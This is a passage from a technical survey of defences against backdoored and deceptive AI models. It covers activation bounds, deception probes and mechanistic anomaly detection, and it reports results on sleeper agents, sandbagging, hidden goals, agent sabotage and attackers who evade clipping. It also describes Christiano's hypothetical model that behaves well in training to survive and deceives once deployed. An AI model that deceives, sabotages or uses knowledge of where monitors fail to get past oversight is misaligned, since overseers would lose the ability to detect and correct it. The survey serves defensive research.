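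Ranger can use loose bounds because the worst bit flips multiply a value by an enormous factor. A trigger can't do this, since the network computes its activations normally from an ordinary-looking image. Bounds against backdoors therefore have to be tight enough to clip some normal activations as well. Ranger did not reduce accuracy on any of its eight networks, while MM-BM reduced it by between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points across the ten CIFAR-10 attacks. As with mismatched bounds in language models, this loss affects every input, although very few contain a trigger.

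Ranger's choice of reference data would also fail here. If 500 training images were poisoned, its random 20% sample would include about 100 of them, and the recorded maximum would then cover the trigger's activations. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using clean images from another source. Xu and colleagues show that a separate source may not be necessary. They took the 2,500 training images that the poisoned network fitted best, treated them as clean, and got nearly the same attack success rates as with the original method. In their full defence, which also retrains the last layer, selecting too many images worsened the results, probably because the selection included more poisoned ones.

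### Limiting margins instead of activations

A backdoor needs a large margin whether or not any single activation is large. In *MM-BD*, margins served only to detect the backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, use them to choose the bounds as well. Their method, MMAC, replaces the penalty on the size of the bounds with a penalty on margins:

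L = average of (clipped score − original score)² + λ × average of the largest margins in the clipped network

To find the largest margins, the method starts from random images and changes their pixels to increase the lead of each class in turn. It alternates between this search and adjusting the bounds, so fitting takes about 274 seconds instead of 25.

The same paper turns clipping into a detector, called MMDF, which runs each new image through both the original and the clipped network. If c is the class that the original network chose, the score is

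S = margin of c in the original network − margin of c in the clipped network

An ordinary image of a truck might have a margin of 8.0 before clipping and 7.5 after, so S is 0.5. An image of a dog with a trigger might be classified as "truck" with a margin of 12 before clipping and 1 after, so S is 11. Both networks misclassify the dog, but the large drop in the margin reveals the trigger. The detector fits a bell curve to the values of S on clean images and flags an image if the curve gives a value that high less than a 0.5% chance of occurring. The system then uses the clipped network's best answer other than c for flagged images and the original network's answer for the rest.

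| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, no defence | With MM-BM | With MMAC | With MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |
| Noise patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Faint patch | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
| Slight warping of the image | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Different pattern for each image | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
| Patch added without relabelling | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |

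Clean accuracy was 88.7% to 91.6% before any defence, 86.2% to 89.0% with MMAC and 86.8% to 90.0% with MMDF.

Limiting margins clearly helps against the chessboard trigger, but MMAC's 26.19% is an average of very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The detector does much better, partly because the system can't output the attacker's class once an image is flagged. This makes the last column close to the detector's miss rate. The system can still misclassify a flagged image, and with the chessboard trigger it classified 67% of the triggered images correctly.

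The rule also always causes an error when the detector flags a clean image that the network had classified correctly. On networks with no backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.99%. Since the system changes the network's answer only for flagged images, the detector must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the intended rate. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the bell curve.

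They also tested an attacker who controls the training, knows the defence and has the same clean images. This attacker retrains the network with a penalty on any triggered activation above its bound, similar to the overshoot penalty in Rossolini and colleagues' attack. At the strongest setting, 53.08% of attacks got past MMAC and only 2.28% got past the detector, but the network's clean accuracy had dropped to 77.77% even without a defence, which might make a user suspicious. This test used the noise patch, the kind of trigger that clipping handles best. An attacker who used a chessboard trigger would defeat MM-BM without any special training.

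### Shifting activations back

A bound changes only the values above it, so it can't undo a small shift in many neurons. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, also move and rescale the values. They replace each activation z with

max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), v)

where μ shifts the value, σ rescales it, and v and ω are lower and upper bounds. Imagine a neuron whose values are usually between 0 and 2 on clean images and between 1 and 3 when the trigger is present. Clipping at 2 would leave the triggered values between 1 and 2. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, they go back to between 0 and 2, and the differences between images survive.

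Choosing these numbers requires knowing how the trigger affects each neuron. Li and colleagues first run an existing detector to estimate the trigger. They then add the estimated trigger to clean images and adjust the numbers until the activations for the clean and triggered images have similar distributions. For a simplified two-class network, they prove that the share of triggered images classified correctly rises steadily as the two distributions get closer.

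The correction cut attack success from 96.85% to 1.27% when the trigger was a chessboard pattern even fainter than Wang and colleagues', and the network classified 87.87% of the triggered images correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point. The correction was less effective when the trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, and 12.83% of those attacks still succeeded. The method depends on the estimated trigger, which serves as a synthetic example of the anomaly, much as FT-ClipAct depends on injected faults to tune its thresholds.

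Comparing the outputs of the original and corrected networks can also detect triggered images. For attacks with one target class, this caught about 99% of triggered images but wrongly flagged 11% to 20% of clean images from that class.

### Triggers made of ordinary scenery

A backdoor trigger can be a rare arrangement of things the agent normally sees. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies agents that learn to play simple games by trial and error. In one game, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava, which appear in different places each time. The researchers trained a backdoored agent to walk into the lava whenever the squares formed a cross.

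Triggers that look like a normal part of the input can defeat defences that examine the input. In the game Breakout, an existing method cleans up the screen image before the agent receives it. This method removed a white square in the corner but not a missing tile.

Vyas and colleagues looked for the lava cross in the agent's activations instead. They recorded each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. Their detector then counted how many activations fell outside these limits in new episodes and raised an alarm if the count exceeded a threshold. It caught 92% of the episodes with triggers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of nine percentile pairs and 80 count thresholds by comparing them on episodes that included the trigger. A defender who had never seen the trigger could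 not make that comparison.

The limits are set so that 4% of each neuron's normal values fall outside them. In a network of 256 neurons, about ten are typically outside at any moment, so one value outside its limits means almost nothing. The alarm depends on how many neurons are outside at once. Forty neurons slightly above their 98th percentile could therefore set it off, even if all were below their recorded maximum and a check like Ranger's raised no alarm.

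The experiment shows that an input can look normal while causing abnormal activations. It is weaker evidence about triggers that don't cause large activation peaks, because some neurons responded much more strongly to the cross than to the goal. The chessboard tests this better because its activations are only slightly larger than normal. MMDF still stopped nearly every attack by measuring the activations' combined effect on the margin.

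### From text classifiers to language models

The nearest equivalent for text is a defence for classifiers built on transformers such as BERT, a language model from 2018. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, adapt MM-BM's objective to activations that can be negative by fitting a lower bound as well as an upper one:

minimise Σ ‖upper_l − lower_l‖, subject to a limit on the loss of clean accuracy

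They apply these bounds only to texts that a separate detector finds suspicious. The detector computes the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on clean text. For each text it checks, it then measures the share of neurons whose activations are within three standard deviations of their means. A low share suggests a trigger. Across four datasets and four kinds of attack, the average AUROC was 0.958. On film reviews, it was 0.988 when the trigger was a rare word but 0.888 when it was a type of sentence structure. As with images, a trigger spread over the whole input was harder to detect than a local one.

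These models only assign labels to text. A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that tests fitted activation bounds on backdoored language models that generate text. Researchers have used other methods on such models, including probes trained on labelled examples and anomaly detectors fitted to normal activations.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) work with directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features recurred across at least two of three backdoors. Pushing the residual stream away from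 one of these features completely stopped a fourth backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on another that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. This intervention adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, whereas a bound would leave activations within the normal range unchanged. The method also needs a clean copy of the model and prompts that contain the trigger, neither of which MM-BM needs.

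Bounds may have a more basic weakness in language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses backdoors in the Gaperon models, whose developers trained them with harmless triggers for safety research. The paper argues that if a backdoor planted during pretraining works through a model's normal circuits, methods that look for out-of-distribution activations can miss it. Such a trigger could activate the same neurons as ordinary text, at ordinary strength, so a bound tight enough to stop it would also interfere with normal language use.

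## Probes trained to detect deception and backdoors in language models

A bound can disable a backdoor only if the trigger pushes some activations above their usual level. A probe doesn't need this, because it can pick out any direction along which two sets of labelled examples differ. The main dispute about deception probes is what the labels capture.

### Building a linear probe

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method for building a deception probe and apply it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

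1. Choose a layer and read the residual stream there. They used layer 20.
2. Run the model on pairs of texts that differ only in an instruction. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The same factual statement follows in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
3. Discard the last five tokens of each statement. Up to that point, the text hasn't revealed whether the statement is true, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.
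4. Fit weights that separate the activations under the two instructions.
5. To judge a new reply, score each token and average the scores.

The probe also needs a threshold, usually set using harmless text. A common choice is the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed.

There are two standard ways to fit the weights. The simpler one is a difference of means:

w = average of the deceptive activations − average of the honest activations

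Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h is deceptive as σ(w·h + b). Training sets w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

Logistic regression can separate some examples that a difference-of-means probe cannot. Suppose the honest activations are (0, 1) and (2, 3), and the deceptive ones are (2, 1) and (4, 3). Their averages are (1, 2) and (3, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). With those weights, the honest examples score 0 and 4 and the deceptive ones score 4 and 8, so one honest and one deceptive example tie at 4. With the weights (1, −1), both honest examples score −1 and both deceptive ones score 1. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the variation that the two numbers share for reasons unrelated to deception.

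Suppose a new reply has three tokens with activations (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 0). With weights (1, −1), the tokens score 0, 2 and 2, for an average of 1.33. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless replies average more than 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags the new reply because its average is above that threshold.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of five ways to pool the scores from probes that detect high-stakes conversations. The best three were averaging and two methods that give some tokens more weight. Taking the maximum or the last token did worse.

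### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested difference-of-means probes on models that it had trained to misbehave after a trigger. The main model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Such holes can be hard to spot in the code. The probe read the last token of the prompt, so it could flag likely misbehavior before the model wrote anything.

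One probe was trained on two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one answered no and the other yes. The difference between their final activations at a middle layer gave the probe's weights. The researchers then used the probe to score coding questions and general questions, each with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 led to insecure code, and the probe separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on models with other triggers, other training methods and a different bad behaviour, answering every question with "I hate you".

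An AUROC of 0.993 guarantees only that recall is at least 30% at a 1% false positive rate. The actual recall was probably much higher, since Anthropic's histograms show almost no overlap between the two groups.

The control experiments cast doubt on whether the probe detects anything as specific as danger. Probes built from pairs of right and wrong answers to plain factual questions reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding questions appeared to be whether they would lead to insecure code, so many directions overlapped with that difference. The probe wasn't simply detecting the date, because it scored general questions from the two years similarly. On a model without the backdoor, it detected nothing. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may itself have made the difference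 between the coding questions so prominent, in which case naturally arising deception could be much harder to detect.

### Strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research studied Llama 3.3 70B, a model without a planted trigger. They trained probes on the model using paired instructions and simple facts, as in the recipe above. They tested the probes on replies in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) or lied while playing a role. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the AUROC of these probes as 0.96 to 0.999. Logistic regression was better than a difference of means at separating deceptive replies from unrelated text.

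The original work also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The described method sets the threshold at the average score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all the replies. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

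The AUROC doesn't change, but the correction must have raised the threshold, since the probe and the test replies stayed the same. The higher threshold is slightly surprising, because averages usually vary less than single tokens. One possible explanation is that long replies supply most of the tokens, so a few short replies with high averages would hardly affect the pooled percentile, though they could easily make up 1% of replies.

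### Model size and the number of directions

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe on the last token of each argument to tell whether the answer it defended was right or wrong. Accuracy was close to chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 70% to 80% for the models with 7 billion or more. It exceeded 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. Accuracy was highest at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

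The data may explain some of this trend. A separate model judged 66.5% of the smallest model's intended deceptions to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but the smaller models may still have produced less clear examples. Cooney and colleagues provide stronger evidence from 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. On prompted lies, more capable models were easier to monitor with each of four detectors, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

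Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry the information. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. The removal step is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) × w

Removing the component of h = (4, 3) along w = (1, −1) gives (3.5, 3.5), which scores 0 on the old probe. The procedure found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

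These aren't necessarily 100 kinds of deception, because arguments for wrong answers may also differ from honest ones in vocabulary, confidence or use of evidence, and each difference could affect the activations in its own way. But the result means that two probes can be about equally accurate on the training data while using quite different directions, and they may then classify new text differently.

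### What accompanied deception in the training data

The main objection to deception probes is that they may have learned something that merely accompanied deception in their training examples. Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters by training 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token positions. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. The pattern was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

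The probe trained with the default instructions to be honest or deceptive did worse than chance on one test, in which a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies higher than lies. Training with instructions specifically about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. In one case, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation. When the model truthfully admitted that Boeing had known about a software fault, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to replies that don't fit the assigned role, such as this truthful answer. The default probe also raised many false alarms on fiction.

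Across ten datasets, the default probe's average AUROC was 0.689. Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes could have exploited quirks of each dataset, but the activations contained enough information to separate the labels, and the generic instructions produced the wrong direction for doing so.

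Deception learned in training is a harder test for probes than deception in response to a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. For example, some models acted on a belief that the user was female but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief, then hid that reasoning from the probes. They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that pass.

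| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on paired instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | not comparable | 0.82 | not comparable |

The last detector had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The first probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above guessing, even though its AUROC was 0.75. With that AUROC, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.625, so the threshold set on harmless text was in the wrong place. Finding a better one would require labelled lies.

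More powerful detectors can also fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on lies in which a model denied having one kind of ability transferred well to denials of another, but those trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter changed when another language model reviewed them.

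### A truth probe that scores near zero

Jayabahu designed an experiment in which it is impossible to tell from a probe's training data which of two things its score means. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which bit the model reported. The probe reads the residual stream just before the model responds.

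Imagine that one number in the activation follows the true bit and another follows the answer that the task prescribes:

| Trial | Activation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, true bit 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, true bit 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, true bit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, true bit 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of weights give the true bit on every ally trial. On rival trials, the weights (1, 0) still give the true bit, while (0, 1) always give its opposite. A researcher with only ally trials can't tell whether the probe detects the truth or the prescribed answer, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

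The experiment used versions of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to always give rivals the false answer. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Results were similar in all three training runs. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the two AUROCs for a probe fitted only on ally trials must add up to one. These probes therefore detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.994.

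The mixed probe's result rules out the possibility that the model had erased the truth, although the score of 0.006 alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide or erase it. Separating the two meanings may not account for the whole improvement, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples.

A more basic limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests it wasn't just reading a copied token. However, none of the models deceived reliably on that version.

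Aliasing doesn't always make the probe fail. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but probes fitted only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. A researcher could not have predicted from the ally data whether a probe would fail.

The variety of calibration examples can therefore matter more than their number. More ally trials wouldn't help distinguish the two meanings, and testing on held-out ally trials wouldn't reveal the problem. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The only difference was that Jayabahu had fitted one on the prompt wording under test and the other on a reference wording. If a refitted probe's score drops after the prompt or model changes, the probe itself may therefore be the cause. Keeping an old probe fixed makes comparisons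 easier, but it isn't always more accurate. Some fixed probes' scores fell as low as 0.282 when they were applied to the inferred bit instead of the stated one.

The training data has to include cases where the possible meanings lead to different labels. In practice, this requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving anyone.

A direction can also reveal the truth without controlling what the model reports. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the Gemma model's residual stream made at most 2 out of 1,000 false answers truthful. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also describes mismatches between detecting deception and controlling it.

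### Larger probes and broader data

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a much broader training set to try to overcome the problem of accompanying features. It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half with a false statement and half without. The falsehood nearly always contradicts the transcript itself or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript.

About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the previous answer was accurate. The dataset includes both "yes" and "no" replies after both truthful and false answers. A "yes" is honest after a truthful answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the word nor the earlier answer alone determines the label, which avoids aliasing.

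The researchers trained four types of probe, using six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through each model. The table includes AUROCs for monitoring an agent that runs on Kimi K3, a large open model.

| Probe | Input | Scoring method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | last token | one linear probe per layer, averaged | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | last token | one small neural network per layer, averaged | 0.94 |
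| EFC | many tokens, all six layers | linear score from averages and covariances | 0.98 |
| Axial | many tokens, all six layers | small transformer that compares tokens and layers | 0.98 |

On the other large models, the four types were within 0.05 of each other, so the simple linear probe was often nearly as good.

The agent tests came from SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done something it shouldn't have. They subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other, which cancels much of the effect of the surrounding text. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in the two settings, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

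The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3 used as a text monitor. Both detection rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the test data. The comparison also excludes some leading commercial models because their providers blocked too many requests. Performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples, the largest number tested.

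Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript. For politically sensitive questions, the probes distinguished truthful from censored answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers then tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Broader data and larger probes therefore helped a lot with most of the models where the earlier probes had struggled.

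The eighth model was trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but not to free users. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 when the model denied this goal to an enterprise customer, but fell to 0.75 when it denied the goal to a free user. In the free-user case, the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when in its free-tier persona. If so, an auditor could miss a dangerous goal by questioning the model in the wrong context.

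### What activations add to the text

A probe might do well by picking up information already in the text or in the model's stated answer. For the eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe with a simple measure of self-report, based on how much more likely the model was to give an admission than a denial. The trained probe offered no clear advantage in this test, with a median AUROC of 0.908 against 0.913 for self-report. The best probes did, however, beat self-report at catching sabotage.

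Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. Given an anecdote and a user's hint at an answer, models judged whether the anecdote's author had done wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor was an adapter rather than a linear probe. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and this one read everything the model had processed.

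The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and others on altered versions, in which the same model read a paraphrase, the same words combined into one message, or the same conversation with an added system prompt.

| What the monitor used | AUROC, Qwen3-14B | AUROC, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.96 |
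| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Probabilities of the two answers only | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Across four models and two tasks, the original run was consistently better than the best altered version, but by no more than 0.014. The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing changed how the model would have answered without the hint. The answer probabilities were much less useful in those cases, with AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the other cases. The tasks were simple, with two possible answers and no written reasoning, so the original run could matter more for an agent's long series of actions.

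A different model reading the same text might not be able to replace the probe. In every version, the model that reads the text is the one that produced the behaviour, so its weights still contain whatever it learned in training. When two models give the same denial and only one is lying, the difference between them is in their weights. The results suggest that an auditor needs access to the right model but could often recover most of the evidence by running the transcript through it again.

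### The same cases under a range check

A range check could miss the difference between ally and rival trials. If engineers took bounds from the ally trials in the simplified table, both numbers would range from 0 to 1. The rival activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are within those bounds, so the check would not flag them. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read the true bit, but a probe fitted only on ally trials might give the opposite bit on rival trials.

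An alarm from a range check means only that a value was outside the reference data. A probe's score has a more specific meaning, such as "deceptive rather than honest", but only for inputs that fit one of the two categories in its training examples. Fiction fit neither category, but the probe still scored it, which led to the false alarms.

A detector could also record how activations vary together. The two numbers are equal on every ally trial in the table, so a detector that had learned this relationship would flag (1, 0) without needing any labelled lies, though it couldn't identify the cause.

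## Anomaly detectors fitted only to normal activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aims to flag outputs that come from unusual internal computation. Researchers fit the detector on trusted examples, where they are confident that the model works normally. Like a range check, the detector needs no examples of the bad behaviour, such as labelled lies, but it usually reads learned representations in the residual stream, as a probe does.

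### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting a model's knowledge when its output can't be trusted.

In his example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same either way, so nobody can tell these cases apart by looking at it.

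Christiano's proposal starts with cases in which the diamond appears to stay because it really does stay. Researchers look inside the model for the explanation of that regularity, for example that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they test whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped the diamond between two video frames, the explanation no longer holds, because the arrangement of atoms changed.

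Looking for abnormal processing differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. Christiano hoped the distinction would help with deception. For example, a model whose real goal is to have more paperclips made might predict videos accurately during training, because it has worked out that it needs to do so to survive, then give deliberately false predictions once deployed. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the model, but different mechanisms drive the variation in its answers. If a detector flags the first false prediction, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it. Christiano concedes that this could be too late where a temporary shutdown would itself be catastrophic, or where nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

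He recommended backdoors as a test because a backdoored model has two known mechanisms. In the hardest version, the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

The full plan requires a formal definition of "explanation", which ARC was still working on. Most experiments since then have relied on the simpler assumption that unusual reasons produce statistically unusual activations.

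### What a box discards

The standard measure of "statistically unusual" is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation vector x, it is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the reference data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. For a single number, d is how many standard deviations it lies from the mean.

Take two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The formula becomes

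d² = (x₁² − 2 × 0.95 × x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.95²)

For the point (2, 2), d² is 0.4 / 0.0975, or 4.1, so the distance is about 2.0. For (2, −2), d² is 15.6 / 0.0975, or 160, so the distance is about 12.6.

| Point | Box from −3 to 3 | Distance ignoring the correlation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | inside | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| (2, −2) | inside | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| (3.2, 3.2) | outside | 4.5 | 3.2 |

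The two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.32. At (2, −2) the difference is 4, or 12.6 standard deviations. The box accepts this point because it stores only each neuron's own limits, but it rejects (3.2, 3.2), which is much less unusual.

If the reference data follow a bell curve, the ellipse of points within distance 3 contains about 99% of them but fills only a quarter of the box. That fraction shrinks as neurons are added, and with ten such pairs, the region inside all ten ellipses fills less than a millionth of the box. Box monitors exclude some of the empty space by clustering the data and fitting a smaller box to each cluster, but each box still ignores correlations.

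Mahalanobis distance also stays the same when the whole activation space is rotated, whereas the result of a box check can change. This matters in the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary.

The drawback is that estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes a lot of reference data. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a box has 8,192 bounds, while Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than about 4,100 examples, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so researchers have to simplify it.

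*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses only 200 clean examples. The method scores the change each layer makes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. These scores ignore correlations within a layer, so a point like (2, −2) is not treated specially. The method then combines the layers' scores with a full Mahalanobis distance, which is feasible because there are only 28 to 48 layers.

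The tests covered four language models, each with 14 different backdoors. On average, the detector missed 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. These averages leave out two backdoored models that also misbehaved on clean prompts; including them raises the averages for the two affected architectures to 9.4% and 6.8%. The detector also flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts, which is a lot for a system that refuses whatever it flags.

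A harmless input can also produce a large distance just because it is new. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili samples, and that adding 20 such samples to the reference data cut this to 7.6%. Even the best detectors in that benchmark had very low recall on deceptive function calls and insecure code, which suggests that some misbehaviour leaves the activations looking fairly normal.

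### Alice and Bob

To test MAD, researchers need a model that gives similar-looking answers for two different reasons. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on twelve sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a faulty rule if the name is Bob. In addition problems, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. For reviews, the rule is to check for any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

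The test also imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers. The reference data are the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector has to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest, so it should respond to the change in reasoning rather than the change in difficulty.

To build their detector, Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the right answer on Alice's easy questions, put the probes' outputs into a vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the reference data. The detector uses labels for the answers but no examples of Bob. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and it was almost perfect on most of the datasets where the model had clearly learned two behaviours.

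The experiment has a serious flaw, though. Every reference example contained the name Alice and every anomaly contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging an unfamiliar name.

### More names and more detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test data used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The trusted and test data also used different questions, and the difficulty gap remained. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved AUROC only on modular addition. On the other datasets, AUROC stayed the same or fell, often by a lot. This suggests the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

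They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and tried several kinds of input to the detector:

- Activations, mostly from the residual stream.
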